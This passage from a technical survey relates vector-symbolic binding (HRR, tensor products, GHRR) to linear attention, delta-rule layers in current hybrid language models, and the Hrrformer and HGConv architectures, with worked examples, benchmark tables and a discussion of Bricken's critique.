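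A less obvious drawback of HRR for neural networks is that its compression depends on the choice of coordinates. *Geometric Analogue of Holographic Reduced Representation* (2007) calls convolutions "basis-dependent lossy compressions of the tensor product". If one rotates all keys and queries of a linear-attention head together, every dot product stays the same, and so does the output. The same is not true of HRR. Rotating the key (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and convolving any value with this key yields two identical components, each 0.71 times the sum of the value's components, so the rest of the value is lost. Training a plain linear-attention layer does not favor coordinates in which the compression preserves this information.

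What HRR gets in return is nesting. The matrix $M$ is far too big to serve as a value in its own layer.

### A running sum instead of a cache

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, arrived at the matrix $M$ for reasons of cost. Softmax attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so the work for a text of $N$ tokens grows with $N^2$. They replaced the exponential of the dot product with $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function called a feature map, and kept the division that makes the weights add up to one:

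$$M_i = M_{i-1} + v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top, \qquad z_i = z_{i-1} + \phi(k_i), \qquad o_i = \frac{M_i\, \phi(q_i)}{z_i \cdot \phi(q_i)}$$

Each new token adds one outer product to $M$ and one vector to $z$, so computation grows in proportion to $N$ while memory stays the same size. A network that carries a fixed-size state from one step to the next is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which is why Katharopoulos and colleagues titled their paper *Transformers are RNNs*. They reported results close to those of softmax attention in image generation and speech recognition, with generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. The results were not as close on other tasks. Irie and Gershman (2025) write in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that the original linear transformer performs well below the softmax version in practice.

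In VSA terms, the numerator is tensor-product unbinding with $\phi(k)$ as the role. The denominator is a single number and changes only the length of the result. The feature map has a larger effect. Katharopoulos and colleagues applied a function to each component that equals $x + 1$ for positive $x$ and $e^x$ otherwise. Its output is always positive, which keeps the attention weights positive but prevents any two roles from being perpendicular. For example, the keys (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) point in opposite directions, but the feature map turns them into about (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. A memory with these roles would return nearly the same blend of stored values for both keys.

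Other feature maps bring the scores closer to those of softmax, but matching the exponential exactly would require a $\phi$ with infinitely many components.

### Fast weight programmers

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces the same computation to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. A fast weight programmer has a slow network and a fast network. Training sets the slow network's weights, which then stay fixed. For each input, the slow network produces two vectors and adds their outer product to the fast network's weights, so the fast weights act as a short-term memory. In linear attention, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ make up the slow network, $M$ is the fast network's weight matrix, and the query is the fast network's input.

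Schlag and colleagues also make the link to Smolensky, writing that his roles and fillers "directly translate into keys and values", so his theorems about cross-talk and retrieval error carry over. They note that Smolensky's roles and fillers come from someone who already knows the structure to be stored, whereas a fast weight programmer learns all its vectors. The algebra therefore does not guarantee that a learned key stands for anything like "subject" or "object".

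Irie and Gershman point out that the identity implies a transformer without softmax can keep a cache that grows with the text and still compute nothing that a fixed-size matrix couldn't. On their reading, softmax makes the pairs worth storing separately because it can pick one out of a large set.

This is also relevant to the objection that a head has no bound vector to unbind. Without softmax, whether bound pairs are ever formed depends on the order of multiplication the programmer chooses. Scoring the cached keys first forms no outer products, while maintaining $M$ forms one for every token, and the outputs are identical. This choice of order isn't available in a softmax head.

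### The delta rule

Plain addition works badly when a text gives an existing key a new value. Suppose the key (1, 0) stores (2, 1), and the text later pairs the same key with (−1, 3). The additive memory then returns their sum, (1, 4), which matches neither value. VSA superposition has the same weakness. You can delete a pair from a VSA memory by subtracting it, but only if you know its filler.

The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, looks the old filler up. Schlag and colleagues built it into linear attention. Leaving out the feature map, the layer reads the value currently stored at the new key, removes it and writes the new value:

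$$\bar v_t = M_{t-1} k_t, \qquad M_t = M_{t-1} - \beta_t\, \bar v_t k_t^\top + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top$$

The write strength $\beta_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. With a key of length one and $\beta_t = 1$, the new value replaces the old one completely, and the example returns (−1, 3). With $\beta_t = 0.5$, it returns (0.5, 2), halfway between the old and new values.

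The rule also changes what happens to overlapping keys. Store (2, 1) at (1, 0) and then (−1, 3) at (0.6, 0.8), with $\beta = 1$ both times. The result is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is still a sum of outer products, and so a tensor product representation, but the role of the older pair has moved from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the newer key. The newer key therefore retrieves exactly (−1, 3). The query (1, 0) now returns (0.68, 2.44), which is slightly further from the older value (2, 1) than the (1.4, 2.8) returned by the additive memory. The same change that deletes the older pair's contribution at the newer key thus interferes with retrieval at the older key, and the most recently written pair is always retrieved exactly.

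Irie and Gershman describe both rules as steps of gradient descent on different losses. The additive rule lowers $-v^\top M k$, which has no minimum, so storing the same pair again always strengthens the association. The delta rule lowers $\tfrac12 \lVert v - Mk \rVert^2$, which is zero once the key returns the right value, so storing the pair again then changes nothing.

The delta rule also loses the order independence of superposition. Two VSA memories can be merged by adding them, but a delta-rule memory depends on the order of writes whenever keys overlap. This limitation affects *Glance* (2026), a method in which a language model ranks retrieved passages before answering from them. Its model has delta-rule layers, so the states for separately processed passages cannot be joined in arbitrary order, and its main version processes the selected passages again.

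Schlag and colleagues tested the rules on sequences of 40 key-value pairs with only 20 different keys, so that keys often received new values. The model had to return the latest value for a given key. The additive rule failed, and the delta rule beat all the alternatives they tried. They then trained language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. The models in each column had almost the same number of parameters:

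| Attention | 40 million parameters | 90 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| Linear, additive rule | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 |

The delta rule closed well over half of the gap to softmax attention in the smaller model and a little under half in the larger one. The difference between the delta and additive rules was far greater when the memory carried over from one text segment to the next without being cleared. The larger model's perplexity then rose above 260 with the additive rule, which keeps superposing new associations on old ones, compared with 29.4 with the delta rule.

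The denominator also proved unnecessary. Removing it from the larger delta-rule model lowered perplexity from 32.1 to 31.5, although training failed unless the transformed keys and queries were rescaled so that the components of each summed to one. Irie and Gershman report that later linear models also omit the denominator. Without it, the read-out is just a matrix times a query, as in Smolensky's scheme.

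### Delta-rule layers in current language models

The delta rule looks inherently sequential, since each write depends on the memory left by the one before. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) removed this obstacle with an algorithm that processes many positions at once during training. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) then combined the rule with a gate $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole memory before each write:

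$$M_t = \lambda_t M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \lambda_t M_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top$$

The delta rule replaces the value at one key, while the gate fades all stored values at once, for example when the topic changes. In the paper's experiments, combining the two consistently outperformed DeltaNet, which has only the delta rule, and Mamba2, which has a gate but adds new pairs without replacing old values.

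*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Moonshot AI, refined the gate further by introducing Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which replaces the single number $\lambda_t$ with a separate one for each component of the key. The gate acts on the key side of the matrix (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026), so a stored role changes direction as it fades, because some of its components shrink faster than others. With the single gate of Gated DeltaNet, fading alone doesn't change the role's direction.

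Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters and mixes KDA with multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of softmax attention that compresses its cache. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed an MLA-only model trained with the same recipe, with a cache up to 75% smaller. Moonshot then scaled the design to 2.8 trillion parameters in *Kimi K3* (2026). Kimi lists 69 KDA and 24 MLA layers for that model. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, its successor, K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 KDA layers but replaces the MLA layers with sparse attention that selects at most 2,048 positions per query.

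Other developers use similar mixtures. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer. Qwen3-Next also uses Gated DeltaNet, and Raschka lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another model with KDA layers.

| Model | Delta-rule layers | Softmax layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi Linear | 20 KDA | 7 MLA |
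| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 MLA |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 KDA | 24 sparse |
| Qwen3.5 | 3 Gated DeltaNet per softmax layer | 1 per group of four |

Developers keep some softmax layers because a fixed-size matrix can recall only a limited number of key-value pairs. They are also still changing the delta-rule layers. Gated DeltaNet and KDA use the same $\beta_t$ to erase the old value and write the new one, while *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) controls the two steps separately. In models without softmax attention, the new design averaged 53.1 on a set of language benchmarks, slightly above Gated DeltaNet's 52.1.

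### Where the VSA reading is literal

*Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) shows that KDA computes its output by multiplying the stored matrix by the query, with no softmax or denominator. Each head is therefore literally a tensor product memory. *DASC* (2026) reports 96 heads in each of K3's KDA layers, which makes 6,624 such memories in the model.

*Stuck on "A"* (2026), which converts 21 of the 28 attention layers of a small Qwen model to KDA, lists the other components of these layers: a short convolution over four neighbouring tokens, the forget gate, and a gate on the output. (The convolution mixes nearby tokens and is unrelated to HRR binding.) The layers also rescale every key to length one, which Smolensky's unbinding requires for a value to come back at its original size. None of this changes how the memory binds and unbinds, but the forget gate changes what the memory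 holds. When the gates of the converted model started close to full retention, the values in the memory grew uncontrollably, and when they started close to full forgetting, the model predicted text worse than random guessing. A classical VSA memory has no such setting, because every pair stays in the sum at full strength.

The identity does not justify describing retrieval as unbinding in the softmax layers of the same models, or in any attention layer of a conventional transformer like GPT-2. To justify it there, one would have to show that the softmax preserves enough of the algebra, or that the model forms bound pairs elsewhere, such as in the residual stream.

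The layers with the exact algebra also may not do the retrieving. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studied hybrid models with Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2 layers and found that the softmax layers look up the answer. The linear layers' matrices hold information about what to look for, which these layers use to build the vector from which a softmax layer computes its query. In these models, tensor-product unbinding helps prepare the query, while the lookup that Dhayalkar describes as unbinding happens in the softmax layers, where the match is only approximate.

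## The Hrrformer: self-attention rebuilt with circular convolution

An HRR memory is the matrix of linear attention compressed into a single vector, so one can try to build an attention layer on that vector. Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023) did this in *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations* and called the model the Hrrformer. They wanted it for malware detection, where a detector that reads a program byte by byte may have to process 200 million bytes. Softmax attention becomes impractical long before that length because its computation grows quadratically.

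Unlike softmax heads, the Hrrformer multiplies keys by values. Oddly, it uses the vector it unbinds from the memory only to calculate a single weight. The output at each position is that position's own value multiplied by the weight.

### From bound pairs to weights

Let $T$ be the number of positions and $n$ the number of components per head, which is the width of the model divided by the number of heads. Each head then goes through these steps:

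| Step | Formula | Shape of the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute queries, keys and values | $q_t,\ k_t,\ v_t$ | three arrays, each $T \times n$ |
| Bind each key to its value | $k_t \circledast v_t$ | $T \times n$ |
| Sum over positions | $\beta = \sum_i k_i \circledast v_i$ | $1 \times n$ |
| Unbind with each query | $\hat v_t = q_t^{\dagger} \circledast \beta$ | $T \times n$ |
| Take the cosine with the value at the same position | $a_t = \cos(v_t, \hat v_t)$ | $T \times 1$ |
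| Apply softmax over positions | $w_t = e^{a_t} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$ | $T \times 1$ |
| Scale the original values | $w_t v_t$ | $T \times n$ |

The model then combines its heads as an ordinary transformer does. The dagger denotes the exact inverse, which can amplify noise unless the vector is unitary. Alam and colleagues' formulas include no step that makes the queries unitary.

The last row of the table is the paper's equation 4, which gives the output as the list $w_1 v_1, \dots, w_T v_T$. A softmax head would instead sum the weighted values across positions. A comment in the published code gives the scaled values the shape $1 \times n$, which would be correct after such a sum, but the code doesn't sum them. It multiplies $T$ weights by $T$ values, which leaves $T$ vectors, and the next line uses all of them.

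The earlier four-component example shows the consequence. The keys (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) stored the values (1, 2, 0, −1) and (2, −1, 1, 0), and the memory was (0, 1, 4, −1). Suppose the queries at both positions equal the first key. Unbinding then gives (1, 4, −1, 0) at both positions, a noisy version of the first value. The cosine of this vector is 0.87 with the first value and −0.29 with the second. Softmax turns the two cosines into weights of 0.76 and 0.24, and the head returns

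- at the first position, 0.76 × (1, 2, 0, −1) = (0.76, 1.52, 0, −0.76)
- at the second position, 0.24 × (2, −1, 1, 0) = (0.48, −0.24, 0.24, 0)

The query at the second position matches the first key, but the second position receives a scaled-down copy of its own value. Softmax attention would return almost exactly the first value at both positions if the query vectors were long enough.

In the prompt "cup red hat blue cup", a Hrrformer head can change the length of the vector it adds at the last "cup", but it can't copy information about "red" to that position. Positions influence each other only through the weights, and each head has just one weight per position.

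This matters less for classification, where the model has to produce a single label for the whole sequence. After its last layer the Hrrformer averages the vectors of all positions, a step known as global average pooling. If only linear steps came between the attention layer and this average, the average would contain

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_t w_t v_t$$

Apart from the factor $1/T$, that is what a softmax head returns for one query. The pooled Hrrformer therefore resembles attention with a single query for the entire sequence, but only loosely, because a feed-forward network sits between the attention layer and the pooling.

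### What the weight measures

The score of a position has a simple relation to linear attention. If the query is unitary, then

$$v_t \cdot \hat v_t = v_t \cdot \Big( \sum_i (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i \Big) + \text{cross-talk}$$

The expression in brackets is the output of linear attention at position $t$. The cross-talk consists of dot products between $v_t$ and shifted copies of the stored values. The cosine also divides by the lengths of $v_t$ and $\hat v_t$. So a position gets a large weight when the value its query retrieves resembles its own value.

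If the values are nearly perpendicular to each other, only the term with $i = t$ remains, and the score measures how well a position's query matches its own key. Softmax attention also computes this number, as one of the $T$ scores for that query, but the query's scores against other positions' keys are usually more interesting.

Alam and colleagues present the layer as doing more than this. Their Theorem A.1 states that Hrrformer attention "approximates an all-pairs interaction between all queries and key-values". The proof moves the query inside the sum over positions, which is legitimate because binding distributes over addition. On the way, the query's index changes from $t$ to $i$, and each query then meets only the key at its own position. The correct expression is

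$$\hat v_t = \sum_i q_t^{\dagger} \circledast k_i \circledast v_i$$

With the index corrected, every query interacts with every key, so the theorem holds in the sense that each score depends on all the keys and values. But the Hrrformer reduces the $T^2$ interactions to $T$ numbers, whereas a softmax head keeps a separate weight for every pair of positions, which determines how much one position's value contributes to the other's output.

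For an image of 1,024 pixels, one head of the Hrrformer has 1,024 weights, which Alam and colleagues rearrange into a 32 × 32 picture. A head of the standard transformer has a 1,024 × 1,024 table of weights, which they have to average over before they can draw a comparable picture.

The short list also saves time and memory. The layer binds and unbinds once per position, so with the fast Fourier transform its time grows as $T n \log n$ and its memory as $Tn$. At 16,384 positions, a softmax head without a mask computes 268 million scores, while a Hrrformer head computes 16,384. Comparing each unbound vector with all $T$ values would give a full table of weights, but the computation would again grow quadratically with $T$.

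### Why the layer needs a softmax

Returning the unbound vector $\hat v_t$ itself would be closer to Plate's scheme and would also move content between positions in linear time. Alam and colleagues report that the model then performs no better than random guessing, which they attribute to noise. Part of the noise is ordinary cross-talk. The rest arises because the vectors come from trained layers and lack the independent random components that Plate's analysis assumes.

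In the malware experiments, the model has a width of 256 and eight heads, so each head sums as many as 131,072 bound pairs into a single vector of 32 numbers, which causes heavy cross-talk. If the vectors were random and unitary, the cosine between an unbound vector and the correct value would be about $1/\sqrt{16{,}384}$, or 0.008, for a sequence of 16,384 positions. Unrelated vectors of this size have cosines of around $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.18, by chance alone. Trained vectors can do better than random ones, for example because frequent byte patterns store many similar pairs that reinforce each other, but the layer can still hardly retrieve one particular value out of thousands.

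Alam and colleagues call the softmax a "cleanup step". They argue that the noise has a similar magnitude in every score, and that adding a constant to all scores leaves the softmax unchanged. They are right about the constant: scores of 0.5 and 0.1 give weights of 0.60 and 0.40, and so do scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Their argument that the noise is similar in every score is much weaker. They give a two-component example in which the responses to two queries share some terms, then ask the reader to imagine the noise as a constant. They do not measure how much of the noise is common to all positions. In the four-component example above, the cross-talk added 3 to the dot product at the first position and subtracted 3 at the second, and the softmax does not remove that difference.

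The Hrrformer compares each retrieved vector with only one known vector, so this step isn't clean-up in Plate's sense either. The value it outputs is free of noise because the layer kept that value separately, much as a softmax head does. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that returning the original values makes the correspondence with standard attention inexact.

The softmax also limits how much the weights can differ. Its inputs are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so the largest weight can be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest. Among 1,024 positions, none can get more than 0.72% of the total weight. Ordinary attention has no such limit, since its dot products can grow with the magnitudes of the vectors. Alam and colleagues tried multiplying the cosines by a learned number, which can sharpen the weights, but it made no meaningful difference to their results. Apparently, picking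 out a few positions did not help on these tasks.

### Results on the Long Range Arena

The Long Range Arena (LRA) is a set of six classification tasks that other researchers published in 2020 to compare more efficient forms of attention. In ListOps, the model evaluates nested expressions with operators such as maximum and median. In Text, it reads a film review one character at a time and decides whether the review is positive or negative. In Retrieval, it decides whether two documents are related. The other three tasks present images as sequences of pixels. In Image, the model names the object in a small photograph, and in Pathfinder, it decides whether a line connects two circles. Path-X is Pathfinder with larger images, which become sequences of 16,384 pixels.

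The table also includes three models without attention. S4 is a state-space model, which carries a running state along the sequence, and SGConv applies very long convolutions. *Holographic Global Convolutional Networks for Long-Range Prediction Tasks in Malware Detection* (Alam, Raff and colleagues, 2024) introduced the third, HGConv, as a follow-up to the Hrrformer. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and the mean excludes Path-X.

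| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| Linear Transformer | 16.13 | 65.90 | 53.09 | 42.34 | 75.30 | 50.55 |
| Luna-256 | 37.98 | 65.78 | 79.56 | 47.86 | 78.55 | 61.95 |
| Hrrformer, one layer | 38.79 | 66.50 | 75.40 | 48.47 | 70.71 | 59.97 |
| Hrrformer, several layers | 39.98 | 65.38 | 76.15 | 50.45 | 72.17 | 60.83 |
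| HGConv | 49.75 | 88.15 | 90.62 | 85.08 | 92.04 | 81.13 |
| S4 | 59.60 | 86.82 | 90.90 | 88.65 | 94.20 | 84.03 |
| SGConv | 61.45 | 89.20 | 91.11 | 87.97 | 95.46 | 85.04 |

With several layers, the Hrrformer beat the Transformer on all five tasks, though Retrieval alone accounts for more than half of the total gain. With one layer, it scored slightly below the Transformer on Pathfinder. Neither the Hrrformer nor any other attention model in the comparison learned anything on Path-X.

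Alam and colleagues describe the Hrrformer's accuracy as near the state of the art, which was true only among variants of attention. S4, a state-space model from 2021, had already scored more than 20 points higher. Alam and colleagues knew about state-space models but considered them outside the paper's scope. S4 and SGConv also solve Path-X, with accuracies of 96.35% and 97.83%, while HGConv and the Hrrformer both fail on it.

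A single Hrrformer layer passes only one number per head to each position, but it scored 5.6 points higher than a transformer that can move whole vectors between positions. Reaching this level of accuracy on these tasks evidently does not require retrieving the value that belongs to a matching key. We can therefore infer little from this result about whether binding can perform the function of attention in a language model, where such retrieval matters a great deal.

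The Hrrformer reached these scores after 20 passes through the training data (epochs), while the published results for the other attention models come from 200. This doesn't show that the others needed ten times as many epochs, because Alam and colleagues lacked the computing power to retrain them and so could not report their accuracy after 20. The Hrrformer also overfitted less on the Image task, where the gap between training and test accuracy was 6.8 points, compared with 27.0 for the Transformer. Its shorter training may account for some of that difference, because it gave the model less opportunity to memorise the training data.

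The headline claim is that the Hrrformer trains up to 280 times faster. This figure is the product of a tenfold reduction in epochs and a 28-fold advantage in examples per second over Luna-256, the most accurate attention model on the benchmark. The 28-fold advantage comes from comparing a one-layer Hrrformer with a six-layer Luna-256. When both had six layers, the Hrrformer was about 10 times as fast. Alam's announcement, *Hrrformer Paper & Code*, compares the Hrrformer with the standard Transformer and reports that it is 23 times as fast and uses 24 times less memory. Those ratios match the measurements for six-layer models on the Text task, where the Hrrformer processed 246 examples per second with 934 megabytes of memory and the Transformer processed 11 per second with 22,135 megabytes.

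### Results on malware

EMBER is a collection of Windows programs, half of them malicious, with 600,000 labelled examples for training and 200,000 for testing. Alam and colleagues cut or padded each program to a fixed number of bytes and trained one-layer models to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. They stopped any model that took more than 10,000 seconds per epoch.

| Model | 4,096 bytes | 16,384 bytes | 131,072 bytes |
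| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 88.43 | out of memory | out of memory |
| H-Transformer-1D | 90.14 | 90.48 | out of time |
| F-Net | 83.55 | 86.00 | 86.40 |
| Hrrformer | 90.59 | 91.03 | 89.46 |

The Hrrformer's 91.03% at 16,384 bytes was the best result at any length. This was only half a point above H-Transformer-1D, which uses a hierarchical form of attention, but the Hrrformer trained in less than a fifth of the time. The Hrrformer did slightly worse on longer inputs. It had no advantage on short inputs, and at 512 bytes both the Transformer and Performer, a variant that needs less computation, beat it.

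F-Net is the most interesting rival because it replaces attention with a plain Fourier transform, which mixes all positions in a fixed way. It was also the only other model to finish on inputs of 131,072 bytes. Alam and colleagues attribute the Hrrformer's lead over F-Net to rebuilding the logic of attention with HRR operations instead of using the Fourier transform as a generic mixer. They may be right, but the Hrrformer also has weights that depend on the input, and a model can have those without binding. The comparison doesn't show whether the lead comes from the HRR operations or from the input-dependent weights.

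### Bricken's critique

In November 2022, before the conference paper came out, Trenton Bricken published a short critique of the method, *HRRs Can't Recast Self Attention*. He also wants to bring VSAs into deep learning and finds the experimental results interesting, but he considers the theory flawed and thinks the work represents VSAs poorly.

In the method he describes, the layer adds up all the queries and unbinds the key-value memory with their sum. Each value's weight then depends on how well its key matches every query in the sequence, so all positions get the same list of weights. The current query has no special influence, though it should be the only one that matters when a model predicts the next token.

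The published equations unbind the memory with each query separately rather than adding up the queries. So do the equations in the workshop version, which Alam and colleagues presented in August 2022, three months before Bricken's post. Bricken may have read a different draft. The abstract on EleutherAI's page for *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations* combines phrases found only in the 2023 version with the workshop version's claim of a 370-fold speed-up, so there was probably at least one version in between.

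His objection to identical weights is therefore wrong about the published mechanism but close to right about its effect. The Hrrformer computes one list of weights per head for the whole sequence, rather than one per query, and each position uses a single entry from that list. Changing one query changes that position's score and affects the weights at other positions only through softmax normalisation.

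Bricken's objection about noise is stronger. He asks why anyone would bind every key to its value, add up the results and unbind them to get a noisy estimate of a dot product that ordinary attention computes directly. In the published method, if the values are nearly perpendicular, the useful part of a position's score is $q_t \cdot k_t$, which can be computed directly with $n$ multiplications and no cross-talk.

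Binding might still be useful, because the cross-talk at each position depends on all the other positions, and training might shape it into useful information about the whole sequence. A layer that computed its weights from $q_t \cdot k_t$ alone would lack this information. Training both layers on the same tasks would show whether binding contributes anything, but Alam and colleagues compare the Hrrformer only with other published architectures.

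Bricken considers two repairs. One rebuilds the sums at every step from the tokens seen so far, and the other keeps the queries separate. He concludes that both take time proportional to $T^2$, because each query needs a cosine with every value. This is correct if the goal is a full set of weights for each query. The published layer keeps its queries separate and still runs in linear time, but only because it computes one cosine per query instead of a full set of weights.

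Restricting the layer to earlier tokens wouldn't make it quadratic either, because the memory $\beta$ is a sum, and a model could update both it and the softmax denominator as it moves along the text. The result would be a linear-time layer for generating text, in which each position still returned only its own value. But each way of using the unbound vector has a drawback. Returning it directly gave chance performance, comparing it with all values takes as much computation as softmax attention, and comparing it with one value transfers no content between positions.

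Finally, Bricken worries in a footnote that incorrect masking might explain the good benchmark results. Masking hides positions that a model should not use, such as later words when it predicts the next one. The published code does apply its mask late. It adds the key-value pairs of all positions to the memory before lowering the scores of the masked positions, so their pairs remain in $\beta$. In a model that predicts text, this would leak information about later words. The LRA and EMBER tasks, however, classify complete sequences, so the model may use every position. Here the mask excludes padding, the filler that brings short sequences up to a common length, and padding left in the memory is more likely to add noise than to raise accuracy.

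The 2023 paper doesn't cite Bricken, but it makes more cautious claims than the workshop version. The workshop version presented the method as recreating the logic of attention "without applying approximations to the attention mechanism". The 2023 paper calls the method an alternative form of attention that is not mathematically equivalent to standard attention, acknowledges that it slightly abuses the assumptions of HRR, and adds the explanation of the softmax.

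### Holographic global convolutions

The follow-up model, HGConv, drops queries and keys. Each layer binds the vector at every position to a single learned vector. It then convolves the results along the sequence, which gives each position a weighted sum of the vectors at the others, with learned weights that depend on distance. It unbinds this sum with a second learned vector, applies a gate, and adds the result to the layer's input. Alam and colleagues expect the unbinding to extract the useful features and discard those the convolution mixed in unnecessarily.

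HGConv solves the Hrrformer's main problem by moving whole vectors between positions, but it no longer looks anything up by content. Its two role vectors stay fixed after training, so binding and unbinding are multiplications by fixed matrices, as in the mapping of VSA operations onto GPT-2. The convolution along the sequence takes time proportional to $T \log T$, which in theory is slightly worse than the Hrrformer's linear growth, but HGConv was faster in practice.

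It was also more accurate, with 93.56% on EMBER at 16,384 bytes. The difference was much larger on Drebin, a collection of Android malware, where the models had to identify which of 20 families each compressed application file belonged to. HGConv reached 90.15%, S4 88.38% and the Hrrformer 57.28%. The Hrrformer was also well behind an older method that compares files by hashing, without a neural network, and scored 83.6%.

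Alam and colleagues also found that LRA scores predict malware performance poorly. SGConv came first on the LRA but had a median rank of fourth on the malware tasks, whereas HGConv came third on the LRA and first on every malware task. SGConv is the closest model to a control for HGConv because it also uses long convolutions but has no binding step. However, the two models also construct their convolutions differently, so HGConv's lead on malware can't be attributed to binding alone.

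## Attention built from matrix-valued and other forms of binding

The Hrrformer's memory is one short vector per head, which is too small to return the values it stores. A tensor product matrix can return them but is too big to be used as a value in the same layer. Generalized holographic reduced representations (GHRR), a VSA published in 2024, cover the range between the two. A 2026 revision of the paper describes an attention layer built with GHRR.

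### From phasors to blocks

GHRR starts from FHRR and replaces each phasor with a small unitary matrix. A matrix is unitary if its inverse is its conjugate transpose (written †), which one gets by swapping rows and columns and reversing the sign of every imaginary part. A GHRR vector is a list of $D$ such blocks, each of size $m \times m$, and binding multiplies the blocks that stand in the same place:

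$$(A_1, \dots, A_D) * (B_1, \dots, B_D) = (A_1 B_1, \dots, A_D B_D)$$

Unbinding multiplies by $A_j^\dagger$, and superposition is still addition. A 1 × 1 unitary matrix is a phasor, so FHRR is the case $m = 1$.

For larger blocks, the order of binding matters. For instance,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = -BA$$

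This helps with nested structures. Take a dictionary whose entries are themselves dictionaries with the same two keys:

$$H = K_1 * (K_1 * V_1 + K_2 * V_2) + K_2 * (K_1 * V_3 + K_2 * V_4)$$

FHRR binds both $V_2$ and $V_3$ to the product of $K_1$ and $K_2$, so trying to retrieve either one returns their sum. In GHRR, the products $K_1 * K_2$ and $K_2 * K_1$ differ, so removing the outer key and then the inner key retrieves the right value. The older solution is to permute the components at every level of nesting. In the GHRR group's tests on deep trees, adding permutation kept retrieval perfect to greater depths than GHRR binding alone, but accuracy then fell more steeply.

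Block size also controls how much of the tensor product survives binding. Each block is the product of a unitary matrix and a diagonal matrix of phasors. If $A = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)$ and $B = S\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu)$, then

$$(AB)_{kl} = \sum_{n=1}^{m} u_{kn}\, s_{nl}\, \lambda_n \mu_l$$

The entries of $AB$ are mixtures of the products $\lambda_n \mu_l$, and together they determine all $m^2$ of these products as long as $S$ contains no zeros. Products of phasors from different blocks never appear. With four phasors per vector, the full outer product has 16 entries, and the choice of $m$ decides how many of them enter the result:

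| Block size $m$ | Number of blocks $D$ | Products that enter the result | Equivalent to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4, the diagonal | FHRR |
| 2 | 2 | 8, two blocks on the diagonal | an intermediate scheme |
| 4 | 1 | 16, the whole matrix | tensor product |

Unlike Smolensky's outer product, GHRR binding produces a result no bigger than its inputs. But the inputs are already matrices, so they take up more space from the start. With $m = 4$, a vector with four phasors takes up 16 numbers. Binding also takes about $m$ times as many operations as it does for FHRR vectors of the same total size.

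In return, GHRR stores combinations of several vectors better. With 900 numbers in total, the group found that a sum could hold about 275 single vectors whatever the block size $m$. When each item was four vectors bound together, the sum could hold 83 items for $m = 1$ and 299 for $m = 4$.

### Attention as two matrix products

An attention head also multiplies matrices, which is what GHRR exploits. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are one block each of a query, a key and a value vector, the attention formula is, apart from the usual scaling,

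$$O = \mathrm{softmax}(Q K^\dagger)\, V$$

The first product binds the query to the inverse of the key, and the second binds the resulting weights to the value. (The entries of $QK^\dagger$ are complex in general, so the softmax needs a real score, such as their real parts.)

Applied to a single token, this formula compares the rows of that token's query block with the rows of its own key block. One part of the token's representation can then influence another part, but no information passes between tokens.

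To let tokens attend to each other, the group binds each one to a position matrix $E_j$ and adds up the results, and it does the same for keys and values:

$$Q = \sum_j E_j\, \phi_q(x_j), \qquad K = \sum_j E_j\, \phi_k(x_j), \qquad V = \sum_j E_j\, \phi_v(x_j)$$

Here $\phi_q$, $\phi_k$ and $\phi_v$ are encoders that turn a token into a block. Let $E_j$ be one-hot, with a single one in row $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The product $E_j\,\phi_q(x_j)$ then has one row of the token's block in row $j$ and nothing in the others, so the sum stacks the tokens. For two tokens,

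$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} q_1 \\ q_2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad K = \begin{pmatrix} k_1 \\ k_2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Q K^\dagger = \begin{pmatrix} q_1 \cdot k_1 & q_1 \cdot k_2 \\ q_2 \cdot k_1 & q_2 \cdot k_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the ordinary table of attention scores. After the softmax, row $i$ of $O$ is the weighted average of the values for query $i$. Each of the $D$ blocks acts as one head. The main remaining difference from a standard head is that the encoders contain fixed random phasors.

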